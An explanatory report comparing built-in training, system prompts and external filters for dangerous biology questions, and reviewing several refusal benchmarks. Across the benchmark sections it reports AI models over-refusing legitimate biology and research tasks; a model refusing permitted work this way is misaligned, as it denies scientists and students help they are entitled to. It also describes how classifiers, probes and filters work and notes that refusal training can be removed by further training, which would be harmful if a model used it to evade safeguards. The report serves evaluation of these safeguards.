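# Comparing built-in model safeguards with system prompts and external filters for harmful biology questions

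## The three layers of protection and the terms used to compare them

AI assistants built on large language models answer biology questions ranging from school homework to laboratory problems. Some of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves medicine and research but could also help someone cause harm. Developers use three main methods to prevent dangerous answers. Safety training changes the knowledge a model holds or the answers it gives. A system prompt is standing instructions that the deployer places before the user's message. An external filter, which engineers also call a guardrail or controller, works outside the model's answering process and can warn, edit or block.

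Biology is difficult for all three layers because the wording of a question often doesn't show why someone is asking it. Researchers working on a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, so they may ask the same question as someone planning harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this example and also cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

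Knowing the user's profession is of limited help. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The physician Céline Gounder counts five cases and discusses each one in *Anthropic report* (2026).

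*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes that only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of biomedical research articles bears on catastrophic misuse. The paper, written mostly by researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, sorts 542 test questions into three tiers of risk. It describes the boundary of dangerous biology as a gradient, with no clear line for developers to enforce. A safeguard that blocks biology questions broadly will therefore mostly block legitimate work.

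### One request, from account to review

The first check on a user who asks an assistant about a virus may happen before they ask the question. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer trusted access, which means looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked, while everyone else gets the standard safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits select institutions and considers their biosafety and security controls. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

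The question then goes to an input filter, usually a classifier, a model trained to label a request or answer as allowed or not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a fast first classifier that scans every conversation. It checks only whether the topic falls in a sensitive domain such as biology, and flagged conversations go to a slower second model. When one of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Fable 5 fires, the system instead hands the request to Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills, and the user gets that model's answer. Anthropic trains these classifiers from a set of written rules, which it calls a constitution, that separates allowed content from content it wants to guard.

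The next layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives as text along with the user's question. A company with a tutoring app, for example, might use it to limit the assistant to school biology. The system prompt does not change the model itself, and its instructions are effective only to the extent that training has taught the model to prioritize them over the user's words. OpenAI tests this prioritization with attacks in which a user tries to override instructions from the system or the developer.

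The model's response then depends on its safety training. Traditional refusal training treats each request as either safe or unsafe and teaches the model to comply or decline. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) calls this approach brittle in fields like biology, where a general answer may be harmless and a fully detailed one dangerous. It proposes safe-completion training, which is based on the safety of the answer instead of the request. The model learns to give the safe part of an answer and leave out the rest.

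A probe is a small classifier that can run while the main model is writing. It reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it produces each word) instead of the text the model writes. OpenAI uses probes on Astra and calls them "activation classifiers". If a probe detects signs that harmful content may follow, the system pauses the text streaming to the user and runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or lets the stream resume.

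The output filter checks the model's answer. On Astra, this filter is the slower second model, which assigns each flagged response to a category in a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. OpenAI deliberately made the filter stricter than the model's trained refusals, so it withholds some dual-use laboratory help that those refusals do not cover. The filter may therefore block an answer the model has produced even when both layers are working as intended.

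Some safeguards act after the model has answered. Accounts that reach a risk threshold get deeper automated review and sometimes human review, which can lead to anything from closer monitoring to a ban. OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting past one layer than about persistent probing, since it expects that a person planning serious harm would need repeated, tailored help. This kind of review needs records, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for a model available only to vetted organisations, states that use of the model requires 30 days of data retention by default for safety monitoring.

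### Who controls which step

Many people use a model through another company's product. That company sends its users' questions to the developer through an API (a programming interface) and adds its own instructions and checks. The developer and the other company therefore each control part of the path between the user and the model. This division changes if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set by training that make up the model.

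| Step | Who controls it when the developer hosts the model | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | The developer for its customers; the building company for its own users | Nothing, unless the new host adds one |
| Input filter | Either or both; the company cannot switch off the developer's | Nothing, unless the new host adds one |
| System prompt | Mostly the building company | Whatever the new host writes |
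| Safety training | The developer | It stays in the weights, but further training can weaken it |
| Probe | The developer, since API customers do not see activations | Nothing, unless the new host builds one |
| Output filter | Either or both, as with input | Nothing, unless the new host adds one |
| Later review | The developer for accounts; the company for its users | Nothing, unless the new host keeps records |

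The two parties can cooperate. A company using OpenAI's API can attach a safety identifier to each end user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole application. The developer can also remove its own filters for a chosen tester. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that OpenAI did this for an earlier model so that SecureBio could assess the model's abilities without the filters before release.

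When a model's weights are public, only the safety training is left, and it is weak protection on its own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a catalogue of safeguards from an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that refusal training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. Anyone who has the weights can undo this training by training the model further. A responsible host can put filters back around an open model, but nobody can make every host do so.

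The access path is everything a request passes through before an answer is delivered, namely the provider, model, prompt and filters. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) evaluates biology assistants along this path. Its downstream controller has four possible actions, in increasing order of severity: allow, warn, redact and refuse. An API-level refusal is a block returned by the provider's system rather than a refusal written by the model. It never reaches the controller, so the controller cannot reverse it, and an evaluator who looks only at the final outcome may wrongly credit the controller with the block.

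Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are two access paths to the same underlying model. Fable is generally available behind safeguards, and Mythos is reserved for vetted organisations. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. This small gap is weak evidence of how much the safeguards affect work closer to the guarded topics.

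A developer can also rely less on one layer and more on another. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life-sciences model that OpenAI offers to approved organisations, has no automated real-time blocking. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully enable weaponisation. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) names vetted access as the primary safeguard, backed by monitoring and the threat of revoking access. Measuring only refusals would greatly understate how well such a model is protected.

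### The wider range of safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards against biological misuse in two ways. One is by level. Model-level measures modify the model's parameters, system-level measures monitor or restrict what goes in and out without touching them, and societal measures lie outside the AI system altogether. The other is by function:

- Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model or removes it, for example by filtering the training data.
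- Behavioural alignment shapes how the model responds, chiefly through refusal training.
- Detection and intervention covers classifiers, other automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, and the review of accounts over time.
- Access control governs who may use which capabilities.
- Supporting ecosystem mitigations help others defend themselves. The Frontier Model Forum includes here the screening of orders by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

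In the terms used here, safety training covers capability limitation and behavioural alignment, while external filters belong to detection and intervention. None of the Forum's tables list the system prompt. It is a system-level measure because it doesn't change the model's parameters, but its function is to shape the model's responses, which the Forum classifies as alignment. The Forum may have left it out because its members, who wrote the taxonomy, train models, while the system prompt is a tool for those who deploy them.

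The Forum also classified each technique by how established it was in July 2025. Basic refusal training and automated input and output monitoring appeared in every member's published safety framework, and data filtering appeared in some. The Forum still classed verifying users' identities and restricting capabilities according to the user as experimental or proposed. OpenAI and Anthropic now run such programmes for biology, so that part of the catalogue is out of date.

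Probes are one of two kinds of safeguard that don't fit neatly into the three layers. This report counts them as external filters, even though they read the model's internal activations, because they don't change its parameters and can only interrupt an answer. They are unusually dependent on the model they monitor. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune a separate set of probes for each one.

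The other safety training method is to remove hazardous data before the model is trained. This limits what the model learns, whereas refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and changes whether the model provides it. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a removed capability can re-emerge when a model combines harmless material in unexpected ways, and that removing too much data damages the model's useful knowledge of biology.

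Refusals can lower a model's test score even when it knows the answers. On a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, Astra answered 63.33% correctly. When OpenAI counted every refusal and partial answer as a success, the score rose to 90.00%. The second score is an upper bound, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong, but the first is clearly not a measure of what the model knows.

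### Two errors, and how to count them

A safeguard can fail by letting a dangerous answer through (a false negative) or by withholding a legitimate one (a false positive). A false positive that takes the form of a refusal is called an over-refusal.

Developers deliberately accept more of one error to reduce the other. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), an outside evaluation, reports that the model refused preclinical exam questions in anatomy and physiology, along with standard cases of inherited metabolic disease. The evaluation could not determine which safeguard was responsible. In August 2026, an updated classifier cut biology-related handovers to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's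 tests. Anthropic still keeps a safety margin by blocking some requests that are very probably harmless.

To compare safeguards, an evaluator needs questions already labelled dangerous or legitimate, and a count of the outcomes for each label. The counts below are invented.

| | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous questions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Legitimate questions | 30 | 170 | 200 |

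The true-positive rate is the share of dangerous questions that the assistant blocks, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate questions that it blocks, here 30 out of 200, or 15%. Selectivity, which statisticians call Youden's J, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 65 percentage points. A perfect safeguard scores 100, while one that blocks everything, blocks nothing, or blocks at random scores zero. This makes selectivity more informative than the refusal rate alone.

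Selectivity can still mislead when reported alone. An assistant that blocked 35 of the 50 dangerous questions and 10 of the 200 legitimate ones would also score 65, but it would answer five more dangerous questions and block twenty fewer legitimate ones. Which assistant is better depends on how bad each error is, which no formula can determine. Mahato therefore reports selectivity and the burden on legitimate questions separately and sets a 20% limit on the burden. A provider's own refusals can exceed that limit before any later filter runs.

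Rates from a test set are also a poor guide to the mix of people a live service turns away. Suppose, to invent another figure, that one request in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 requests, the assistant in the table would block 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 15,000 legitimate ones, so nearly everyone it blocked would have had a good reason to ask. A false-positive rate that looks tolerable on a balanced test can be a serious problem in a field where almost all the questions are harmless.

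All these figures depend on what counts as blocked. Mahato counts warnings and redactions as interventions, along with outright refusals, but this label does not show how much information remains in the text the user receives. A safe completion may withhold the dangerous part of an answer and still not be counted as blocked, because it contains nothing that looks like a refusal.

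## Testing the whole assistant on dangerous and legitimate questions

Testers must first decide which questions an assistant should refuse, and from which users. A sensible policy might be to answer a virologist's question about growing a virus but refuse the same question from an anonymous member of the public. The test's labels must reflect this decision because they determine which responses count as errors.

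Marshall and colleagues' BioTIER contains 542 test questions in three sets, each with an explicit recommendation about who should get an answer.

| Set | Prompts | Content | General public | Verified researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow band of the highest-risk material | Refuse | Refuse |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | Refuse | Answer, with institutional oversight |
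| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, plus harmless questions about risky subjects | Answer | Answer |

They allow one exception in the first row, for vetted specialists who check whether a model still holds knowledge its developer tried to remove.

The headline scores are based on the table's column for the general public. BioTIER-refuse pools the first two sets into 398 prompts that a model should decline, and BioTIER-permit contains the 144 it should answer. An assistant for verified researchers that followed the table's recommendations exactly would refuse 249 of the 398 prompts and score 62.6% on BioTIER-refuse, which would make it look like a mediocre safeguard. The pooled score therefore suits products open to everyone, but a product with vetted access needs a separate score for each set.

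Checking who the user is has its own problems. Marshall and colleagues mention shared credentials and the difficulty of verifying a person's intent as well as their identity. The alternative is to judge requests by content alone. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that this works poorly for AI tools for biological design, because nobody can yet reliably predict whether a design will be toxic or cause disease. It argues that this leaves developers with a difficult choice between impeding legitimate research and allowing risky access.

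### How BioTIER grades an answer

Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the BioTIER prompts by hand. Each prompt entered the set only after three rounds of review and a consensus. The writers varied length, tone and directness so that a model could not do well just by reacting to alarming words. Sixty of the 144 permitted prompts are "close to the boundary", meaning they concern a risky subject at a level that is harmless or common knowledge.

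Marshall and colleagues gave each model each prompt ten times, as a single question with no tools or follow-up. If the provider's system blocked the request, they recorded a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller language models voted on whether the reply contained the specific information the user had asked for. A full answer with a warning counted as an answer. Replies that gave general information in place of the requested details counted as refusals, as did safe completions that left those details out. The three models reached consensus on about 96% of the replies they graded.

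The grading did not check whether answers were accurate or usable, so the share of dangerous prompts answered is an upper limit on how much help a model gives. The test also left out jailbreaks, long conversations and languages other than English, so the scores describe only how models respond to direct requests in English.

### What 52 models did

The first runs covered 52 models from ten developers between 6 April and 24 June 2026, although the paper's charts label some of these runs "May". The models correctly refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 dangerous prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most.

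The models differed much less on the harmless prompts, and most answered more than 98% of them. The main exceptions were the strictest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, the lowest share, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary for general readers, attributes this over-refusal to errors of judgement on borderline questions. The paper's breakdown by theme mostly supports that reading. Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 33 of the 144 harmless prompts, 23 of them among the 60 close to the boundary. But it also refused 10 of the 84 prompts on ordinary biology, or about one in eight questions with no obvious link to anything dangerous. Opus 4.7 consistently refused 21 of the 60 and 7 of the 84, and a teacher or a laboratory would notice either model's error rates.

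Marshall and colleagues think the trade-off between refusing dangerous prompts and answering harmless ones is real but limited, and the results for the other strict Claude models give them some support. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 94.1% of the dangerous prompts, and its score on the harmless ones lies between 86.3% and 89.4%. Sonnet 4.6 refused 2.3 percentage points more of the dangerous prompts than Opus 4.6 and at least ten points more of the harmless ones. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strictness, but it suggests that the last few points of protection may bring the largest increase in refusals of harmless prompts.

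A high overall score can also hide a weakness on one theme. For each of the four strictest models, between 42% and 45% of the dangerous prompts it answered were on the same theme, whose name the paper withholds.

Only 10 of the 398 dangerous prompts were consistently refused by all 52 models, and the least strict model answered 95.2% of the 398. A strict assistant's score is therefore a poor guide to what people can find out from AI in general.

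### Models released since the first runs

Scores from spring 2026 are already old. In a July re-run of four models, three models' scores on the dangerous prompts changed by 12 to 28 points, and SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. The latest published results, in SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), cover 6 October to early November.

Claude Opus 5.5 was stricter than any model in the original group. It refused about 99% of the dangerous prompts, but on 29 October it answered only 37.3% of the harmless ones. A week later it answered 56.7% of the harmless prompts, and its refusal rate on dangerous ones had barely changed, so its selectivity rose from about 36 to about 56 percentage points. It still refused 43.3% of the harmless prompts, whereas none of the 52 earlier models refused more than 23.7%.

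By contrast, the correct refusals of xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80% over the month, while it continued to answer 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts. Its selectivity was therefore roughly 78 points in November, still above that of Opus 5.5. SecureBio reports that most other models it tracks have been steady so far.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026) describes one scientist's experience of over-refusal. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds to research a method for removing human DNA from patients' samples before sequencing, while every other model in the comparison answered. The scientist also found the safeguards erratic, because an earlier Opus model refused questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of viruses. This account covers one person's experience and a careful comparison on only one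 question, but it is consistent with the low score that SecureBio measured a month later.

SecureBio also uses BioTIER to test models before release. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio tested several variants of OpenAI's model that had the same weights but different safeguards. Only the variants with full production safeguards represent the assistant that the public uses. An evaluator who tests a version with some filters switched off should say so when reporting the results.

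### Changing the target while keeping the task

Marshall and colleagues note that BioTIER's harmless prompts are generally shorter, less creative and more conceptual than its dangerous ones. This is a weakness because a model could separate the two sets partly by style rather than by danger.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, avoid most of this problem by using matched triples. Each of their 47 triples contains one protein-design task in three versions, which differ in the protein or organism the task concerns. Fixed rules, drawn from public databases and official lists, assign each version to a tier:

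- A benign prompt concerns a human protein with no biosecurity flag.
- A borderline prompt concerns a protein from an organism that laboratories handle at biosafety level 3, the second-highest containment level, or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
- A dual-use prompt concerns a protein from an organism on the US list of select agents or one that needs the highest containment level, or a protein that the database UniProt marks as a toxin.

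If a model answers the benign version and refuses the dual-use one, the kind of task cannot be the reason. The versions match closely but not exactly. In the one triple printed in the paper, they name different software and ask for slightly different performance, and the dual-use version explicitly states the target's regulatory status. A refusal of that version might reflect the stated status rather than any understanding of the protein.

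In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on RefusalBench, giving each model all 141 prompts five times with the same short system prompt. Three judge models sorted the replies into five classes, from full compliance to no usable response. One judge came from NVIDIA, so a separate pair of judges graded the NVIDIA model in the test. The judges rarely disagreed about whether a reply was a refusal. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), which compares a model's replies with its internal activity, also uses five labels: "comply", "refuse", "hedge", "partial" and "evade".

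The paper defines a strict refusal in more than one way, which matters when comparing its figures with those from other studies. In the results tables, strict refusals include both direct refusals and indirect ones, where the model deflects or answers a different question. Partly helpful replies count as answers.

### Why the refusal rate ranks models wrongly

The models that refused most often in RefusalBench were not the best at telling dangerous questions from legitimate ones. The table lists five of the seven models with the highest refusal rates. It omits Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6.

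| Model | All prompts refused | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 100.0% | 76.6% | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 100.0% | 33.3% | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 87.7% | 57.9% | 29.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 78.7 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, refused more than any other model. But it refused 95.3% of dual-use prompts and 91.5% of benign ones, so its refusals indicate almost nothing about risk. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by selectivity, the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign one. It refused 81.7% of dual-use prompts and 3.0% of benign ones. Kimi therefore refused 13.6 percentage points more of the dual-use prompts than Grok did, but 88.5 points more of the benign ones.

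The overall refusal rate is misleading. The three tiers are the same size, so the overall rate is the average of their individual rates. An assistant that refused every dual-use prompt and no benign one would have an overall rate between 33% and 67%, depending on how many borderline prompts it refused. A very high or very low rate is therefore a sign of poor judgement on this test. On a live service, where nearly all questions are legitimate, the ideal overall rate would be close to zero.

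Comparing Opus 4.6 with its successor is more informative than any comparison between companies, because the prompts and the developer stay the same. Refusals of benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%, so selectivity fell from 66.7 to 23.4 points. Based on the majority result for each prompt, 23 prompts, 21 of them benign, went from answered to refused, and none went from refused to answered.

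The published confidence interval for the 76.6% figure runs from 70.8% to 81.6%, but it treats all 235 benign attempts as independent, even though the five attempts at each prompt usually end the same way. Treating the 47 prompts as the independent units instead widens the interval to roughly 63% to 86%, which is still well above any plausible figure for Opus 4.6. BioTIER also found more over-refusal in the newer model, although the increase was smaller.

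Weidener and colleagues call the change a regression in calibration, not an improvement in safety. The regression in calibration is well supported, but RefusalBench cannot rule out an improvement in safety, because a model that already refuses 100% of the dual-use prompts has no room to improve on them. Opus 4.7 might resist disguised requests better than Opus 4.6, but RefusalBench could not detect this because it includes no attacks.

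Selectivity alone is still not enough to choose a model. Grok 4.20 scores 12 points higher on selectivity than Opus 4.6, but it answered 18.3% of the dual-use prompts, while Opus answered none. If the test rates held on a live service where one request in 10,000 is dangerous (an invented figure), a service that switched from Grok to Opus would refuse about 16,600 more legitimate questions for each additional dangerous one it blocked.

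Refusals varied far more by developer than by the developer's country. Weidener and colleagues detected no difference between American and Asian developers, though with so few models they could easily have missed one. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the rest, after adjusting for tier and task type. With each model as the unit of analysis, the 95% interval runs from 5.7 to 77.6, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimate covers refusals from any layer of Anthropic's access path.

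### One model, very different error rates

A model's over-refusal rate depends heavily on the questions it is asked. In tests run in the same month, GPT-5.5 refused about 2% or fewer of the harmless prompts in BioTIER and 57.9% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench. Opus 4.7 refused 21.3% and 76.6%, respectively. RefusalBench consists of detailed technical requests, mostly for protein design, while many of BioTIER's harmless prompts are questions a student might ask. Even within RefusalBench, the rate at which Anthropic's four models refused benign prompts ranged from 10.1% to 100% across eight kinds of task.

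The ranking of two models can also change from one benchmark to another. Grok 4.20 was clearly more selective than Opus 4.6 on RefusalBench, but on BioTIER the published scores were between 80 and 84 points for Opus 4.6 and between 75 and 78 for Grok 4.20. Neither result is wrong, but RefusalBench is more relevant to a reader choosing an assistant for protein engineers, and BioTIER is more relevant to one choosing for a school or the general public.

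### Tasks for agents

BioTIER and RefusalBench both test single replies. But many scientists now use agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps with files and software, and one refusal can end the whole task.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on 107 tasks. Sixty-one are routine tasks adapted from published research. The other 46 are red-team tasks, fictional scenarios that resemble ordinary research but conceal a hazard the agent has to recognise through analysis. The study tested 16 configurations, each combining a model with a harness, the software that lets the model use tools. Every configuration attempted every task three times.

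Refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks, which were legitimate, and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks, which would make its selectivity negative. Configurations that refused more of one set also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that most refusals were reactions to how a request sounded, before any analysis of the biology. The providers' own filters produced most of the refusals.

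About a tenth of the 5,136 runs produced nothing that could be scored, and the refusal rates count those runs as not refused, which lowers the rates slightly. A low refusal rate on the red-team tasks may also mean that agents lacked the skill to spot a hazard, that they spotted it and continued anyway, or both.

In a second version of the test, the agents had to judge whether a task raised a biosecurity concern rather than carry it out. Two groups of models then recognised slightly more of the hazards, rising from 13% to between 14.5% and 19.6%. Filters stopped so many runs that there were few judgements to count, so this is only weak evidence that a model's own reasoning could improve on the filters.

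Wintermute and colleagues caution against treating the routine tasks as perfectly safe, so the negative selectivity does not prove that the safeguards work backwards. They also argue that no single pattern of refusals is correct, and that a public assistant and a platform for verified scientists should meet different standards.

### When is a refusal correct?

The three benchmarks define a legitimate request differently. BioTIER relies on expert consensus, RefusalBench on the official status of the target, and BioSecBench-Refusal on whether scientists have published similar work.

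BioSecBench-Refusal and RefusalBench can score the same refusal in opposite ways. One routine task in BioSecBench-Refusal is to design molecules that bind to a snake toxin, which resembles antivenom development. Wintermute and colleagues count a refusal of that task as a hindrance to research. RefusalBench puts a prompt in its dual-use tier if the target is a toxin, and a refusal in that tier raises a model's selectivity. Nine of the 47 triples in RefusalBench involve designing proteins that bind to a target, and binding to a toxin is often the first step towards neutralising it.

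Weidener and colleagues state that their dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context, and they accept that they cannot tell from their test whether refusing them was right. This uncertainty affects the main ranking. If experts decided that half of the dual-use prompts deserved an answer, an assistant with perfect judgement would refuse the other half and none of the benign prompts, for a selectivity of 50 points. Opus 4.6, which refuses every dual-use prompt and a third of the benign ones, would still score 66.7 and rank higher. Grok 4.20's answers to 18.3% of the dual-use prompts could be either failures or good decisions.

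The paper's second measure is less open to this objection. It replaces the dual-use tier with 15 separate prompts designed so that any well-behaved model should refuse them. Each has an openly harmful aim, asks for practical help and contains no medical or defensive purpose. Selectivity is then the share of these prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused.

Measuring selectivity with the should-refuse prompts instead of the dual-use ones changes the ranking. One model refused 17.0% of the dual-use prompts, 3.8% of the benign ones and 96.0% of the 15 should-refuse prompts, so its selectivity rises from 13.2 to 92.2 points and it moves from eighth place to second. Another rises from twelfth to third. Opus 4.6 keeps its 66.7 points but drops from fourth to seventh. Only one model scores lower on the new measure, falling from 37.9 points to 6.4. Only the top and bottom of the earlier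 ranking seem stable. Grok 4.20 is first on both measures, with 97.0 points on the second, and Kimi K2.6 stays near the bottom with 8.5.

The second measure has more reliable labels but is an easier test. Seven models refused all 15 prompts every time, so their scores depend only on how many benign prompts they refused. The sample is also tiny. The paper gives a lower confidence limit of 95.1% for a model that refused all 75 attempts, but counting each of the 15 prompts as one observation lowers the limit to about 80%. The prompts are secret, for good reason, so outsiders cannot check the labels.

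Applied Scientific Intelligence's public leaderboard, *RefusalBench*, calculates selectivity with the should-refuse prompts and labels this the paper's headline metric, but the paper uses the dual-use version for its main analyses. Anyone quoting a RefusalBench score should therefore check which measure it is. The leaderboard also lists nine models as refusing at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, although the paper reports 89.3% for one of them.

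Everyone who wrote the RefusalBench paper works at Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company that sells AI for science and benefits when models refuse less. BioSecBench-Refusal has 16 authors. Eight of them, including the first and the last, list an affiliation with one of two biotechnology companies, American Wetware and LatchBio, and the paper gives no affiliation for the other eight. SecureBio exists to reduce biological risk, and it received money from several AI firms towards the cost of developing BioTIER, though Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no say in the taxonomy, the prompts or the analysis. These affiliations and funding sources don't make the counts wrong, but they are most likely to matter in the labels, where a strict or lenient view of borderline research directly affects the score.

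Weidener and colleagues say the missing evidence is a judgement by independent experts, prompt by prompt, of whether a refusal was warranted. The panel should include both biosecurity specialists and working biologists, who should not know which model refused which prompts. Where the experts disagreed, the evaluator could report selectivity twice, once counting the disputed prompts as dangerous and once counting them as legitimate. If a model scored higher than the others both times, that would be much stronger evidence that it can tell dangerous questions from legitimate ones than any current ranking provides.

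## Checking what training has put into or kept out of the model

Developers can train a model to decline dangerous questions or keep it from learning the answers. They teach refusals late, after the model has learned from a large part of the internet. To keep knowledge out, they have to remove it from the training text before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns language and facts.

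The benchmarks in the previous section measure only willingness to answer, so an evaluator needs other tests to find out what a model knows. On BioTIER, for example, a model that knew nothing about a dangerous question and replied with confident nonsense would probably count as having answered it.

### Training a model to decline

Refusal training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI also taught its o1 and o3 models to reason about the written safety policy before replying, but the models still chose between complying and refusing.

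*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* changes both stages. The first-stage examples now show three kinds of reply. The model answers harmless requests in full. It gives general guidance without operational detail where the policy restricts the content. If it cannot safely help even in part, it declines, explains why and suggests alternatives.

In the second stage, one grader scores the safety of the reply (s) and another its helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

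r = h × s

In an example with invented scores, a fully detailed answer to a dual-use question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and gets a reward of 0.2. A general explanation scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and gets 0.6. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and gets 0.1. Training therefore favours the general explanation. A severe violation gets no reward, however helpful it is. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, so a refusal that suggests a safer alternative can still get a good reward.

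Under OpenAI's policy, the model should decline if a user states an intention to cause harm, even when the information is general enough to share. Otherwise, the decision depends on whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier.

OpenAI compared refusal training with safe-completion training on 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of which only looked dangerous. In the cleanest comparison, the two models differed only in their safety training. They were equally safe, but the safe-completion model's safe answers scored about half a point higher on a four-point scale of helpfulness. OpenAI also compared GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, with o3, which had refusal training. GPT-5 was safer and more helpful, but it was also newer and more capable, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

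GPT-5's unsafe answers to the biology prompts were also less serious, with 14.7% carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Both figures are shares of the unsafe answers only, so they do not show how often either model gave a seriously harmful answer.

Language models did this grading, but human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with them. The reviewers rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour in general, not only biology. In the matched pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. However, on openly malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the automatic graders found the safe-completion model slightly less safe, although OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably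 minor.

Developers' own figures for biology are often much less informative. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta claimed in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of bioweapons requests. Without a matching figure for legitimate questions, readers can't tell how selectively the model refuses.

### How deep a refusal goes

A model trained to refuse harmful biology questions can still have the knowledge to answer them. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on making refusals more constructive, cites earlier work that found refusal training shallow and brittle. Ordinary benchmarks cannot measure how deep the training goes, because shallow and deep refusals may read the same.

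*BioRefusalAudit* is a small, preliminary attempt to tell them apart. Its author, the independent researcher Caleb DeLeeuw, built it over a hackathon weekend and tested five small models on 75 prompts. For two of the models, he also sorted internal activity into five categories, including biology content, hazard-related vocabulary and refusal. His score, D, compares this activity with the pattern that the written reply would lead one to expect:

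D = 1 − cos θ

θ is the angle between two lists of five numbers, one for the expected pattern and one for the observed pattern. A score near zero means the two patterns match. A high score for a refusal could mean that the hazard categories stayed active while the model declined.

In one model, the scores for refusals and full answers did not overlap. But DeLeeuw had not validated the categories as detectors of biological hazard. In a separate set of 100 harmless biology prompts, the "refusal" category was active in 82 cases where the model answered anyway, so it may respond to biology in general. In his main experiment, he also calibrated the score on the same prompts he then scored. When he calibrated it on other prompts, the order of the harmless and hazardous groups reversed. D is therefore an interesting research idea, but evaluators should not use it to accept or reject a model.

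### Keeping knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the other aim by training several language models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Because the architecture and the amount of training were the same, a difference in knowledge could be traced to the filter. This comparison is rarely possible with commercial models, because few developers would pay to train a second, unfiltered copy.

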